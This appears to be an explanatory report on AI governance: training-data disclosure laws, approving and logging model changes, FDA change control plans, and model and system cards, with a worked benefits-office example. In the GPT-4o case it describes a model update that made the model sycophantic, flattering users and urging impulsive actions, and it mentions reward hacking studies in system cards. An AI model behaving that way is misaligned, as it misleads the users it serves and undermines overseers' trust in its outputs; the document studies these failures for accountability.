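California's Training Data Transparency Act (AB 2013) requires developers of generative AI to publish a "high-level summary" of their training data. It took effect on 1 January 2026 and covers 12 categories of information, including the data's sources, copyrighted material, personal information and any cleaning of the data. According to Morrison Foerster's *Exploring California’s Generative AI Training Data Transparency Act* (2026), the law also applies to companies that substantially modify or fine-tune a model.

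The EU's AI Act has a similar requirement for general-purpose models. Its official template covers every stage of training, but Open Future's *A Step Forward, But Not Far Enough* criticizes it for requiring only broad ranges of dataset size and minimal detail about licensed data.

In *What Training Dataset Transparency Mandates Hide*, Orr (2026) argues that more detail of this kind would not be enough. A list of contents gives little idea of why the data was included or how an affected person could object. People build datasets through improvised decisions, but the documentation presents these as an orderly process, so readers cannot tell that anyone could have decided differently. Orr also finds the early disclosures vague. OpenAI's, for example, lists public internet sources, licensed data, synthetic data, and human-labelled and user data, but copyright holders cannot tell from it whether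 OpenAI used their work.

The benefits office example illustrates Orr's point. The summary "1,000 applications from March 2026, labelled by trained staff" would be equally true of the dataset with 220 wrong labels and the one with 22. It omits whether the labellers saw the flag, who settled disagreements and how the office treated exceptions. A datasheet can include all of this, but one written from memory a year later would be open to the same criticism.

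Summaries are still useful. Hugging Face's *Policy Questions Blog 1* argues that basic information about sources cannot support full accountability but is necessary for other forms of regulation. The Mistral disclosure quoted in Open Future's *5 + 3 + 3 = 0 transparency* is very broad, but it shows that the company trained a model on what users typed into its chatbot, Le Chat. An employer could therefore decide to keep confidential work out of Le Chat.

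The courts may still strike down or narrow the California law. Elon Musk's company xAI is challenging it, arguing that it exposes trade secrets and compels speech in violation of the US Constitution. A federal court rejected the challenge in March 2026, and xAI appealed. LawAI, a legal research institute, expects the appeal ruling to influence how judges treat other AI transparency laws.

The benefits office gains little from either law, because its model sorts applications and is neither generative nor general-purpose. To learn how the vendor chose and labelled the rest of the training data, the office will have to ask for a datasheet in the contract.

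## Approving and logging changes to a model

The vendor retrains its model on the March dataset, calls the result version 1.1 and correctly tells the benefits office that accuracy has risen from 94.0 to 95.2 per cent. But model 1.1 misses 240 problems a month, 40 more than model 1.0. A busy service manager who saw only the accuracy figures might approve the new version without knowing this.

| One month, 10,000 applications | Model 1.0 | Model 1.1 |
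|---|---|---|
| Flags | 1,000 | 800 |
| Right flags | 600 | 560 |
| Wrong flags | 400 | 240 |
| Missed problems | 200 | 240 |
| All wrong predictions | 600 | 480 |
| Accuracy | 94.0% | 95.2% |
| Share of flags that are right | 60% | 70% |
| Share of real problems found | 75% | 70% |

A wrong flag and a missed problem each count as one error, so accuracy rises when the new version removes 160 wrong flags and adds 40 missed problems. The office may still want the new version because fewer applicants would be wrongly suspected, and checking 200 fewer files would save 50 hours a month.

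The gain is much smaller after human review, though. If reviewers still reject 60 per cent of wrong flags and 10 per cent of right ones, 96 wrong flags will remain and the number of missed problems will rise to 296. The total of 392 errors is only 28 below the 420 under model 1.0, although the new model makes 120 fewer errors before review, because reviewers were already catching most of the wrong flags that it avoids.

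### What can change

Retraining is the most obvious way to change an AI system, but there are others. Some of the components below exist only in systems built on language models.

| Component | What it is | A change that is easy to overlook |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | The numbers a model learns in training | The vendor retrains the model on new labels |
| Decision threshold | The score at which the model raises a flag | Someone raises it from 0.60 to 0.72, so application 2026-03-0417, with a score of 0.71, would get no flag |
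| System prompt | Standing instructions to a language model | Someone adds a sentence that affects every answer on one subject |
| Filters | Software that blocks certain inputs or outputs | A stricter filter removes mentions of illness from case summaries |
| Retrieval sources | Documents or databases in which the system looks things up | The housing register switches from weekly to monthly updates |
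| Routing | Rules that decide which model handles a case | Simple applications go to a cheaper model |

In *Silent Updates*, Abraham and Bucknall (2026) place changes to a model's weights in a "model layer" and most other changes in a "system layer". The changes they list include those to the tools a model may use and to the amount of computing it may use for an answer. They point out that current rules focus on the model layer, although many changes happen in the system layer.

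Schnurr (2026) wrote *Evolving AI Systems under the AI Act* for a think tank whose members include Apple and Microsoft. The paper adds changes in human oversight to the list of what should be logged. For example, if the benefits office gave reviewers less time for each flag, the log should record that.

Khan and Saeed (2026) note in *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* that the supplier of an underlying general-purpose model may retrain it, which can alter a medical system's behaviour without any action by the hospital. An update to one system can also affect another. In Schnurr's example, one system estimates how risky an operation would be, and another uses that estimate to decide how sensitive the patient's alarms should be afterwards. The first system's supplier updates its model, which becomes more accurate for elderly patients. The alarm system may then perform worse, because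 its inputs now differ from those used to validate it. Anyone who proposes a change to a model therefore needs a list of the systems that use the model's output.

### From proposal to rollback

A change to the benefits model could go through seven steps:

1. Propose: the vendor's developers describe the change, the reason for it, and what they expect to get better or worse.
2. Classify: the vendor and the office decide whether an existing approval covers the change.
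3. Test: both versions score the same applications, and staff check the differences.
4. Approve: the vendor's product manager approves the version, and the office's service manager decides whether to use it.
5. Release: the new version starts with a small share of the applications.
6. Watch: the analyst compares the live results with the test results.
7. Roll back: the vendor restores the old version if the new one crosses a limit that everyone agreed beforehand.

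The test has to use applications that the vendor did not train on, such as those from April. Both versions can easily score all 10,000. Staff then need to label only the applications on which the versions disagree, without seeing either prediction. Where the versions agree, they are both right or both wrong, so those applications cannot affect the difference in accuracy.

Suppose the versions disagree on 400 applications:

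| | Real problem | No problem | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Only model 1.0 raises a flag | 70 | 230 | 300 |
| Only model 1.1 raises a flag | 30 | 70 | 100 |

Models 1.0 and 1.1 disagree on 400 of the 10,000 files. Model 1.1 is right about 260 of these and model 1.0 about 140, so model 1.1 makes 120 fewer errors. However, it misses 70 real problems that model 1.0 found and finds 30 that model 1.0 missed, so it misses 40 more overall. Labelling the 400 files takes 100 hours, compared with 2,500 hours for all 10,000. The office can only roughly estimate how many problems model 1.0 misses, but this test shows fairly precisely how many more model 1.1 missed in the same month.

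Someone should also read the 70 newly missed files. If most of them concern self-employed applicants, for example, the retraining has probably created a specific weakness that the vendor can fix. The office should set its pass marks before it sees any results, because it is easy to find reasons to accept a version that has already arrived.

For the first two weeks, model 1.1 could score live applications in the background while reviewers still see only the flags from model 1.0. Model 1.1 could then replace model 1.0 for a tenth of the applications.

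The analyst also needs to know what override rate to expect. If reviewers are as careful as before, they will reject 144 wrong flags and 56 right ones, or 200 out of 800. The override rate would fall from 30 to 25 per cent only because more of the flags are right. Without this calculation, a manager might conclude that reviewers had become less careful.

A rollback is possible only if the vendor has kept the old version working, along with its threshold and other settings. Restoring it doesn't correct the decisions made in the meantime. If model 1.1 had handled all applications for two weeks, the office could rescore them with model 1.0 and review the 150 or so that only the old version flags. About 35 of those would have a real problem.

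### "Substantial modification" in the AI Act

Sending every small change through the full procedure would be slow, and a vendor might respond by postponing fixes or bundling them together. The office and the vendor therefore need a rule for which changes require new approval.

The AI Act's rule depends on what the provider planned at the start. Before a high-risk system goes on the market or into service, it needs a conformity assessment, which is a demonstration that it meets the law's requirements. Under Article 3(23), in the text marked up by Osborne Clarke, a later change is a "substantial modification" if the provider did not foresee or plan it in that assessment and it does one of two things:

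- It affects the system's compliance with the high-risk requirements.
- It alters the intended purpose for which the provider assessed the system.

Article 43(4) of the EU AI Act requires a new conformity assessment after a substantial modification, even if only the current deployer uses the system. For systems that continue to learn in use, changes do not count as substantial if the provider determined them in advance and described them in the technical documentation. Annex IV requires that description to be detailed and to explain how the system will stay compliant. It also requires test reports dated and signed by the people responsible.

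For a benefits model, the vendor carries out the conformity assessment without an outside body. It therefore decides how many future changes to plan for, and later whether a particular change fits the plan. Schnurr calls the breadth of the first assessment a strategic choice. Suppose the vendor had planned to retrain the model every quarter with the same types of input, as long as it still found at least 73 per cent of real problems. Model 1.1 finds 70 per cent, so it would fall outside that plan. It would fit if the vendor had promised only to "retrain regularly to maintain accuracy".

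A change outside the plan is substantial only if it also affects compliance or the intended purpose, and the Act does not specify how large a drop in performance affects compliance. Schnurr describes a hiring system with several borderline changes. The employer might retrain it on the latest twelve months of applications, which slightly shifts its performance between groups, or lower the shortlist cut-off through a settings screen the vendor provided. The vendor might also replace the underlying general-purpose model. Any of these could change the risks, but it is unclear which would count as substantial.

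The exception for systems that continue to learn may not cover Model 1.0, which does not learn between releases. The vendor retrains it separately and then supplies a fixed version. If the exception does not apply, the vendor would have to rely on the words "foreseen or planned" in the general definition.

The Commission was still preparing guidelines on substantial modification when Schnurr wrote in June 2026. He suggests that the guidelines include criteria, a list of the kinds of change that can alter a system's risks, and examples of changes that do and do not count as substantial, as EU guidance on medical software already does. He also cites the Commission's general guide to product rules, under which a manufacturer does not have to repeat tests on aspects of a product that a modification does not affect.

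### The FDA's change control plans

In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) can approve changes to a medical device before the manufacturer makes them. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025) explains how this works for devices that use AI. The manufacturer submits a plan with its application to market the device. If the FDA authorises both, the manufacturer can make the changes in the plan without a new submission for each one.

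The plan has three parts, which Carvalho, Mascarenhas and colleagues (2025), in *Predetermined Change Control Plans*, describe in detail:

- The description of modifications lists each planned change and the reason for it. It specifies whether the change will happen automatically or manually, and whether it will be the same everywhere or differ between sites.
- The modification protocol covers how the manufacturer will collect and label new data, retrain the model, test it against acceptance criteria fixed in advance, and release it and inform users.
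- The impact assessment weighs the benefits and risks of each change, including bias. It also covers how the changes affect one another and what they add up to.

The last of these requirements matters because several small changes that are each harmless can cause harm in combination. The distinction between sites would also matter to the benefits office, because a vendor might retrain its model on one office's corrections and then supply it to all its customers, including offices with very different applicants.

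At the end of 2024, only 15 of the 1,016 AI devices that the FDA had approved had a plan, according to Carvalho and colleagues. The guidance explains when a change still needs a new submission and includes a flowchart and example scenarios (Brown and Szewczyk, 2025, *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*). The law firm Knobbe Martens notes that the guidance is not legally binding.

The main limit of a plan is that it covers only changes the manufacturer can anticipate. Freyer, Cobbaert and colleagues (2026), in *The proposed reform of the Medical Device Regulation*, argue that manufacturers of innovative devices often cannot do this. They add that, in American experience, a plan's flexibility depends on what the regulator will accept. The European Commission proposed in December 2025 to introduce such plans into EU medical device law. Freyer and colleagues welcome the idea but think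 it leaves open how to regulate systems that keep learning.

### The Fibresolve update

Fibresolve, an American diagnostic tool, is an example of a change under one of these plans. It analyses chest scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause, and distinguish it from more than 200 similar diseases. The FDA authorised version 1 in 2024 together with a change control plan. Version 2 combines the original model with a second one that also uses the patient's age, sex and forced vital capacity (how much air they can breathe out). If any of this information is missing, the system uses version 1 instead.

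*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) tested both versions on the same 300 patients from two American centres, 83 of whom had the disease. Neither version had been trained on data from these patients. A panel of specialists had established the diagnoses, and surgical tissue was available for 94.7 per cent of patients.

The test measured sensitivity, the share of patients with the disease that the system identifies, and specificity, the share of patients without it that the system correctly clears. Version 2 had to exceed 30 per cent sensitivity and 80 per cent specificity. The test also had to show with reasonable confidence that version 2 was "non-inferior" to version 1, meaning less than 10 percentage points worse on each measure.

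| | Version 1 | Version 2 | Difference, with 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sensitivity, all 300 patients | 41.0% | 44.6% | +3.6 points (−1.2 to +9.1) |
| Specificity, all 300 patients | 86.6% | 88.0% | +1.4 points (−0.5 to +3.7) |
| Sensitivity, 137 patients with high-quality scans | 55.0% | 57.5% | +2.5 points |
| Specificity, 137 patients with high-quality scans | 82.5% | 84.5% | +2.0 points |

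Version 2 passed easily, since both intervals lie far above −10. There is weaker evidence that it is better than the earlier version. The published percentages imply that the versions disagreed about only ten patients and that version 2 was right about eight of them. If the two were equally good, a split at least that uneven would occur about one time in nine. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues call the improvement modest and not statistically significant. Both versions found only 11.8 per cent of cases among patients whose lung capacity was still well preserved.

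The 300 patients came from the study that had supported the authorisation of version 1, so the test included no new patients. Reusing a test set makes a comparison fair and inexpensive, but developers who do so for successive versions can end up fitting their models to it. At least one author is affiliated with the manufacturer, IMVARIA.

The 10-point margin would be too generous for the benefits office. Model 1.1's detection rate for real problems is 5 percentage points lower than model 1.0's, with a 95 per cent interval from about −7.4 to −2.6, so it would pass as non-inferior although it is clearly worse. If the vendor then compared model 1.2 only with model 1.1, model 1.2 could lose another 5 points and also pass. Comparing each new model with the one originally approved, as the Fibresolve test did, prevents this gradual decline.

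The fallback also complicates the records. Version 1 produced the results for 29 of the 300 patients because they had no measurement of lung capacity. If a hospital recorded only "Fibresolve 2" in its decision log, it could not tell which of the two models had assessed a particular patient.

### Triggers based on behaviour

Abraham and Bucknall propose a third approach, intended mainly for general-purpose models that companies offer online. They would replace vague terms such as "material change" with three triggers, each with its own consequence.

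| Trigger | What sets it off | What the provider must do |
|---|---|---|
| Capability | Results on a set of benchmarks shift by more than a fixed amount, the model refuses noticeably more or fewer requests in a safety test, or it gains a dangerous ability | Evaluate the system again in full |
| Drift | Answers to a large, fixed set of prompts shift by more than a fixed amount | Update the documentation |
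| Component | The provider changes the system prompt, filters, retrieval, routing, tools or another part around the model | Log and disclose the change within a set period |

The component trigger is the easiest to apply, because a provider can tell that someone edited a prompt without measuring the effect. It also covers changes that a rule about weights would miss. But it treats a corrected spelling mistake and a new political instruction alike, so a provider that edits its prompts every day could bury an important change among trivial ones.

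The other two triggers depend on numbers that Abraham and Bucknall give only as illustrations, and the two leave open which behaviours matter and how much drift is too much. At the benefits office, Model 1.1 changes 400 of 10,000 predictions, or 4 per cent, so it would set off the drift trigger if the limit were 3 per cent but not if it were 5 per cent.

A provider could also optimise its model for the fixed test prompts while the model's behaviour changes on other prompts. Abraham and Bucknall suggest rotating the tests or letting qualified outsiders use secret ones, but they expect this only to reduce the problem. Their proposal is also poorly suited to models with published weights, because other organisations can modify those models themselves.

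A combination of approaches would probably work best for the benefits office. The vendor could agree in advance on routine changes with numerical limits, including a limit on missed problems, and both organisations could log every change to a component, however small.

### Writing a change log entry

Carvalho and colleagues list what the FDA recommends telling users about each modification, including the reason, the data, any change in inputs or outputs, the new performance and the validation method, with timestamps and a revision history. The entry for model 1.1 adds the people involved, what got worse and the plan for going back to the previous version. If the vendor wrote only "Version 1.1: accuracy improved", an investigator could not learn what the vendor changed, how anyone tested it or who accepted the extra missed problems.

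| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Release | 1 June 2026, 08:00, after two weeks in the background and one week with a tenth of the applications |
| Versions | Model 1.1 replaces model 1.0; the vendor's snapshot identifiers for both |
| What changed | Weights only. The threshold stays at 0.60 and the types of input stay the same |
| Reason | Too many wrong flags, many of them caused by out-of-date addresses |
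| New training data | March 2026 dataset, with a link to its datasheet |
| Approval route | Full approval, because the model finds less than the 73 per cent of real problems that the plan for routine retraining requires. The vendor's legal assessment is attached |
| Test | Both versions scored all 10,000 applications from April 2026. Staff labelled the 400 disagreements blind |
| What got better | Wrong flags fell from 400 to 240. Accuracy rose from 94.0 to 95.2 per cent |
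| What got worse | Missed problems rose from about 200 to about 240. The model lost 70 real problems and found 30 new ones |
| Who did what | Vendor's lead developer proposed it; office analyst tested it; vendor's product manager approved the version; service manager approved its use |
| Why they accepted the losses | 160 fewer applicants a month face a wrong flag. Staff will spend the 50 hours saved on checking 200 random unflagged applications a month |
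| Rollback | The vendor keeps model 1.0 ready until 30 November 2026. The service manager orders a return to it if the checks point to more than 300 missed problems a month |
| Documents to update | Model card and reviewers' instructions |
| Result in use | To follow after the first full month |

The field for what got worse should be compulsory, because people asked only for a summary will tend to report the good news. An entry of "nothing found" is acceptable only if the test field shows that somebody looked, which in this case means counting missed problems as well as wrong flags.

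Writing down the reason for accepting the losses lets people challenge it. The 200 extra checks would help the office monitor the model, but they would find only about five missed problems a month, which does not make up for the 40 that the new version adds. The office would also have to pool several months of results before relying on the limit of 300, because each month's numbers are so small. A service manager who had to write this down might first ask the vendor to test model 1.1 with a lower threshold.

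Nobody should edit an entry after the release, except to add the result in use. Corrections and rollbacks need their own entries, because otherwise a version that ran for three days could disappear from the history. The office also has to log its own changes, such as a new threshold or a shorter review time, since the vendor may not know about them.

### OpenAI's withdrawn update of GPT-4o

In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update of GPT-4o, a model used in ChatGPT, because the update had made the model sycophantic. The model flattered users, validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged impulsive actions. ChatGPT had 500 million weekly users at the time, according to OpenAI's first statement on the matter, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*.

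OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) describes an update that combined several changes, including better use of memory, fresher data and a new reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. A reward signal is a score that makes a model more likely to repeat certain kinds of answer. Each change had looked beneficial on its own, but OpenAI believes that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

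OpenAI reviewed the update before releasing it. The update did well on OpenAI's standard tests, and the small number of users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought the model's behaviour "felt" slightly off, but none of the tests required for a release measured sycophancy. OpenAI released the update because of the good results, despite the testers' vague concern, and later called this the wrong decision.

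The release began on Thursday 24 April and finished the next day. By Sunday OpenAI could see something was wrong. It changed the system prompt late that night to limit the harm quickly, and on Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Having an older version ready kept the incident short, but a slower release would have exposed fewer people to it.

The user trial was a poor check on this update. If people prefer agreeable answers, training on their ratings will push a model towards flattery, and the same preference will make the flattering model look good in the trial.

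OpenAI announced several changes to its process:

- It would add tests for sycophancy to the review before each release.
- Problems with a model's behaviour could block a release, even if the only evidence was testers' judgement and the figures looked good.
- Some updates would go first to users who volunteered to test them.
- It would announce even subtle updates and explain their known limitations.

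The last commitment was about logging. OpenAI had not announced the update in advance because it expected the effect to be subtle, and it admitted that its release notes contained too little information about the changes.

### xAI's unauthorised change to Grok

A few weeks later, a change at Elon Musk's company xAI bypassed review altogether. At about 3:15 a.m. Pacific time on 14 May 2025, someone modified the system prompt of Grok, the chatbot that answers users on the social network X. xAI said in a statement quoted by VentureBeat that the change directed Grok to give a specific response on a political topic and violated the company's internal policies. Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Blames Rogue Tampering for ‘White Genocide’ Glitches* (2025) reports that Grok's answers that week included theories about a "white genocide" in South Africa.

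xAI said that someone had circumvented its existing review process for changes to Grok's prompts, according to Engadget's *Grok kept talking about 'white genocide' due to an 'unauthorized modification'*. The company promised additional checks to stop employees from changing the prompt without review. It also promised to publish Grok's system prompts on GitHub, where the public could comment on every change, and to set up a new team to watch around the clock for problems that automated systems missed.

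xAI did publish the prompts, The Decoder (2025) reported. The outlet also noted that the company had blamed an unauthorised change for an earlier incident in February, when Grok had briefly censored certain sources. The first incident had therefore already given xAI a reason to make its review harder to bypass.

Nobody submitted this change for testing, so better tests would not have helped. The system has to reject a new prompt until a second person has approved it. Publishing prompts lets outsiders see how they change, but only if the published text is the one in use. A manual change log has a similar weakness, because someone who avoids review is unlikely to log the change. Software should therefore record every change automatically and raise an alarm when the running settings differ from the last approved ones.

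The same thing could happen on a smaller scale in the benefits office. Someone with access to the settings might raise the threshold from 0.60 to 0.72 on a busy Friday to shorten the queue. Reviewers would see fewer flags and might welcome the change. But each entry in the decision log includes the threshold then in use, so the analyst could find out when it changed, even if no one had entered it in the change log.

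## Writing model cards and system cards

An unrecorded change to the threshold would also make the office's model card wrong, because the card's test results apply at 0.60. A model card describes one version of a model with one set of settings. Most people read it to decide whether to use the model. An appeals officer or a court would read it later to find out what the vendor told the office about the model and whether the office used it accordingly.

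### The nine sections of a model card

The template from Mitchell and colleagues has nine sections. Some are much more useful than others for holding someone to account.

| Section | Main contents | Use after something has gone wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Model details | Developer, date, version, type, licence, contact | Identifies who built this version and who answers questions about it |
| Intended use | Intended uses and users, excluded uses | Helps to tell a faulty model from a misused one |
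| Factors | Groups, equipment and conditions that may affect performance | Lists the differences the developer thought of |
| Metrics | Performance measures, thresholds, uncertainty | Shows which errors the developer counted |
| Evaluation data | Test data and the reasons for choosing them | Lets a user judge whether the test resembled their own cases |
| Training data | Basic facts about the training data | Leads to the datasheet |
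| Quantitative analyses | Results by group and by combination of groups | Shows who bears the errors |
| Ethical considerations | Sensitive data, risks, precautions | Shows which harms the developer foresaw |
| Caveats and recommendations | Remaining concerns, groups missing from the tests | Shows which limits the developer disclosed |

The version number lets users match a known bug to the version that has it. The contact is the simplest line on the card, but an office with a list of 30 wrong flags needs it to report them. Neither of the two example cards that Mitchell and colleagues published includes a contact.

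Warning labels on food and toys inspired the list of excluded uses, which matters most after a failure. If the vendor's card rules out refusing applications without review and the office does it anyway, the office is mainly at fault. The vendor can hardly claim that the office should have known not to do this if the card rules out nothing. A vendor could abuse the list by excluding so many uses that almost any failure becomes the customer's fault.

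The choice of metrics depends on whose interests the developer has in mind. In surveillance, operators may worry most about suspects the system misses, while the people being watched worry about false alarms. Mitchell and colleagues recommend that developers report all types of error and explain which ones they prioritized.

Results for the whole test set can hide a group for which the model works badly. In one example card, a model that detects smiles in photographs was wrong much more often when it labelled older men as smiling than when it labelled other groups as smiling. Checking each group separately can also miss problems that affect a combination of groups. Mitchell and colleagues cite a failed 1976 lawsuit against General Motors, which hired white women as secretaries and Black men for factory work. The judges noted that the company hired both women and Black people, but overlooked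 that Black women could get neither kind of job.

The other example card compares two versions of a model that scores how toxic a comment is. Version 1 performed poorly on comments containing words such as "gay" and "lesbian", and version 5 scored them more fairly. A user who had only the card for version 5 could not explain a wrong score from version 1.

Mitchell and colleagues hoped that people affected by a model would use its card to seek remedies. *"Model Cards for Model Reporting" in 2024* (2024) raises the concern that cards may suit practitioners and regulators better than the people affected. A benefits applicant probably can't do much with an error rate at a given threshold, but she could use a contact address, a list of excluded uses and a plain sentence about who checks the flags.

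A card is also only as reliable as its writers, as Mitchell and colleagues acknowledged. They doubted that anyone would soon standardise cards enough to prevent misleading results, and saw cards as one of several tools, including audits by outsiders.

### What cards leave out about human review

The toxicity card lists "supporting human moderation" as an intended use and rules out fully automated moderation. A website operator who buys the model therefore knows it needs moderators. But the card does not specify which comments they must read, how many wrong scores they are likely to notice, or where they should report those scores. The only template field that covers any of this is the general contact.

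Later guidance covers human review more fully, but model cards do not yet reflect this. *Model Cards Revisited* (Puhlfürß, Butzke and Maalej, 2025) compiles 43 ethical requirements for model documentation and checks for them in 26 guidelines, three documentation templates and ten real cards. Eight of the guidelines call for an explanation of how people can influence or override predictions, but none of the templates or cards contains one. The ten cards also lack any procedure for contesting harmful behaviour. Earlier studies had singled out half of these cards as good examples, so ordinary cards are unlikely to be better.

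The gap exists because the vendor tests the model by itself, whereas the review takes place in the customer's office. With the same model 1.0, reviewers might catch 60 per cent of the 400 wrong flags in one office and only 20 per cent in another, leaving 160 and 320 wrong flags a month respectively. The vendor can't honestly print either rate on a card for all its customers. But it can describe the review it had in mind, such as someone spending about 15 minutes comparing each flag with the file. Each office can then add the rate it has measured.

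### What system cards add

A *system card* is a longer document about a deployed AI product, including its safeguards and safety tests. It can cover parts that a card for the model alone would leave out, such as filters and system prompts.

AI companies publish system cards mainly for their most capable models. *AI Transparency Atlas* (Mamirov, Azmain and Wang, 2025) compared what five large developers had published about their models. OpenAI's GPT-5 documents described the most extensive safety tests, including attempts by several outside organisations to make the system misbehave. Anthropic's Claude 4.5 documents gave the most detail on the system as a whole. They covered the risks of letting the model act as an agent and investigations of reward hacking, in which a model earns a high score without doing the task as intended.

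Mamirov and colleagues still criticize system cards in general. Many are too vague to act on, and others are incomplete or hard for outside auditors to understand. When something goes wrong, the relevant facts may be scattered across several documents. Even thorough testing by a company can't show how well a particular customer's staff check the output.

In the benefits office, the system includes the model, the threshold, the housing register, the reviewers and the screen they use. Neither the vendor nor the office can describe all of this alone, so the easiest solution is probably for them to write one short document together and name the source of every line.

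### The office's card for model 1.0

As an example of results by group, suppose 250 of the 1,000 flags concern people who moved house in the previous six months, and only 60 of those are right. Of the other 750, 540 are right.

| Line | Entry | Source |
|---|---|---|
| Developer and contact | The vendor; name, telephone number and email address of its support lead | Vendor |
| Version and date | Model 1.0, with its snapshot identifier and release date. Card last revised on 15 April 2026 | Vendor |
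| Intended use | Selecting applications for this benefit that a trained reviewer checks before the payment decision | Vendor |
| Excluded uses | Refusing or delaying a payment without review; treating an unflagged application as checked; any other benefit | Vendor |
| Threshold | The model flags applications with a score of 0.60 or more | Vendor |
| Results, March 2026 | 60 per cent of flags were right. The model found about 75 per cent of real problems, with a plausible range of 65 to 88 per cent | Office |
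| Results by group | 24 per cent of flags were right for recent movers and 72 per cent for everyone else. Missed problems by group: not known | Office |
| Known limits | The housing register can be out of date, which causes wrong flags for people who have moved | Both |
| Who checks | A reviewer checks every flag. Nobody routinely checks the other 9,000 applications | Office |
| What the review achieves | Reviewers reject about 60 per cent of wrong flags (plausible range 50 to 70) and 10 per cent of right ones. About 160 wrong flags and 260 missed problems a month remain | Office |
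| Where to report errors | Staff: the analyst. Applicants: the appeals officer. Contact details for both | Office |
| Who can suspend the model | The service manager | Office |

The estimate of how many real problems the model detects has a wide range because it depends on a random check of 450 unflagged applications. That check found only ten missed problems, too few to divide by group, so "not known" is the right entry for each group's detection rate.

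The results by group are the most useful line for reviewers. Recent movers receive a quarter of the flags but almost half of the wrong ones. A reviewer who knows this can look for a tenancy agreement first. The breakdown also gives the vendor a more precise fault to investigate than an overall figure of 60 per cent.

The card should include the office's review results alongside the vendor's model results, since the applicant experiences the result of both. The vendor might object that weak review can make a decent model look bad, which is a good reason to list the two sets of results on separate lines.

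### What published cards contain

Most of the evidence on real cards comes from Hugging Face, a platform where developers share models. *What's documented in AI?* (Liang, Rajani and colleagues, 2024) examined the 74,970 models on the platform in October 2022. Only 32,111 of them (43 per cent) had a card, but those models accounted for about 90 per cent of downloads.

The cards covered how developers built the models far more often than how well the models worked. About 74 per cent had a section on training, compared with 17 per cent for limitations and 15 per cent for evaluation. Among the 100 most downloaded models, 39 per cent of cards had a limitations section and 47 per cent had an evaluation section. In these top cards, 89 per cent of the limitations sections contained a disclaimer, such as a statement that the model was not meant for production. Such a disclaimer may protect the developer,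 but users can't learn from it which errors to expect. Liang and colleagues detected sections by searching for keywords, so they may have missed limitations described in unusual terms.

By 2025 cards had become more common. In *Anatomy of a Machine Learning Ecosystem*, Laufer, Oderinwale and Kleinberg (2025) found a card for 67 per cent of 1.86 million models. The median length was about 238 words. Cards tended to become shorter and more formulaic as developers adapted one another's models, which is unfortunate because the original card can't describe what the adaptation changed.

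Even long cards for popular models have large gaps. *Automatic Model Card Generation Using an LLM* (Toma, Grewal and Bezemer, 2026) selected 48 cards of at least 1,000 words from the 1,000 most popular models and sorted their contents into the standard template.

| Field | Share of the 48 cards without it |
|---|---|
| Main intended uses | 0% |
| Version | 10% |
| Date | 38% |
| Excluded uses | 40% |
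| Contact | 56% |
| Results for combinations of groups | 92% |
| Decision threshold | 94% |

The figure for thresholds is less of a concern because a model that generates text or images usually has no threshold to report. The missing contact details are harder to excuse. Puhlfürß and colleagues found direct contact details in only one of their ten cards. They also found nothing on where the training data came from or how the developers logged changes, apart from basic version numbers and dates. An investigator could perhaps use such a card to identify the model's version, but not to reconstruct how that version was developed.

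Inconsistent headings make cards hard to compare. Mamirov and colleagues counted 947 different section names, including 97 for information on how to use a model. In their sample of 100 Hugging Face cards, more than 90 per cent covered the model's architecture and test metrics. About 65 per cent mentioned safety tests, often superficially, and about 60 per cent mentioned excluded uses.

They also scored 50 models against a list of desirable information, using three language models that voted on whether each item was present. Some of the largest developers reached about 80 per cent, while most providers fell below 60 per cent. Like the original template, the scoring scheme has no item for human review, so a developer could get full marks without mentioning it. None of these studies shows whether the information in the cards is true.

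#### What users ask

A developer deciding what to add to a card might start with the questions that users ask. *Answering User Questions about Machine Learning Models through Standardized Model Cards* collected 11,278 Hugging Face discussions that contained questions and analysed 419 questions from a random sample. A card that followed the standard template could have answered 178 of them (42.5 per cent). Many of the others were about running the model, such as how to phrase the input or how much memory it needs. The card already contained the answer in 22 cases.

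The same study found that 29 per cent of the discussions were still open with no reply, so the discussion page is a poor substitute for a named contact. The questions are also a poor guide to what accountability requires. Only one of the 178 was about results for combinations of groups, and none belonged under ethical considerations or caveats. The people asking were mostly trying to get a model to work. Applicants whose payments depend on a model don't usually post on Hugging Face, so a card based only on these questions would mostly explain how to use the model.

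Writing a model card can be quick when the information already exists. Liang and colleagues had a Hugging Face employee write detailed cards for 42 popular models that had little or no documentation. Each card took about 40 minutes because the employee was describing what was already known, and downloads of the models rose moderately afterwards. The benefits office's card takes longer because two of its lines, on missed problems and on the detection rate, depend on weeks of checking files.

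### Legal duties

#### General-purpose models in the EU

The European Union's *General Purpose AI Code of Practice, Transparency Chapter* (2025) explains how providers of general-purpose models can fulfil their duty under EU rules to document them. Providers must keep the documentation up to date and protect it from unintended alteration. They have 14 days, barring exceptional cases, to answer justified requests from companies that build on the model. They must also keep earlier versions of the documentation until ten years after the model went on the market. If an update nine years after the launch counts as the same model, the provider could delete the documentation it replaces a year later.

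The accompanying *Model Documentation Form* has fields for the model's name, its public versions, the models it derives from, its intended uses and its training data, and for the form's own version number and date. It has no field for test results or human review. Some information goes only to the authorities, including proof of which model the form describes, such as a digital fingerprint of the model file. A company building on the model would find that proof useful too.

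The code is voluntary. The European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* lists 21 signatories, including Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, so it has to show in another way that it meets the documentation duty. Providers of most open-source models are exempt from the transparency chapter.

The Commission's AI Office began enforcing the documentation rules on 2 August 2026, according to Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026). Fines can reach 3 per cent of turnover or €15 million, according to Stan's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access* (2026). Mätzler writes in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information* that the office sent its first formal requests on 24 August. Companies that receive inadequate documentation from a model's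 provider can complain through a special channel, which Gao describes in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段* (2026), a Chinese news report.

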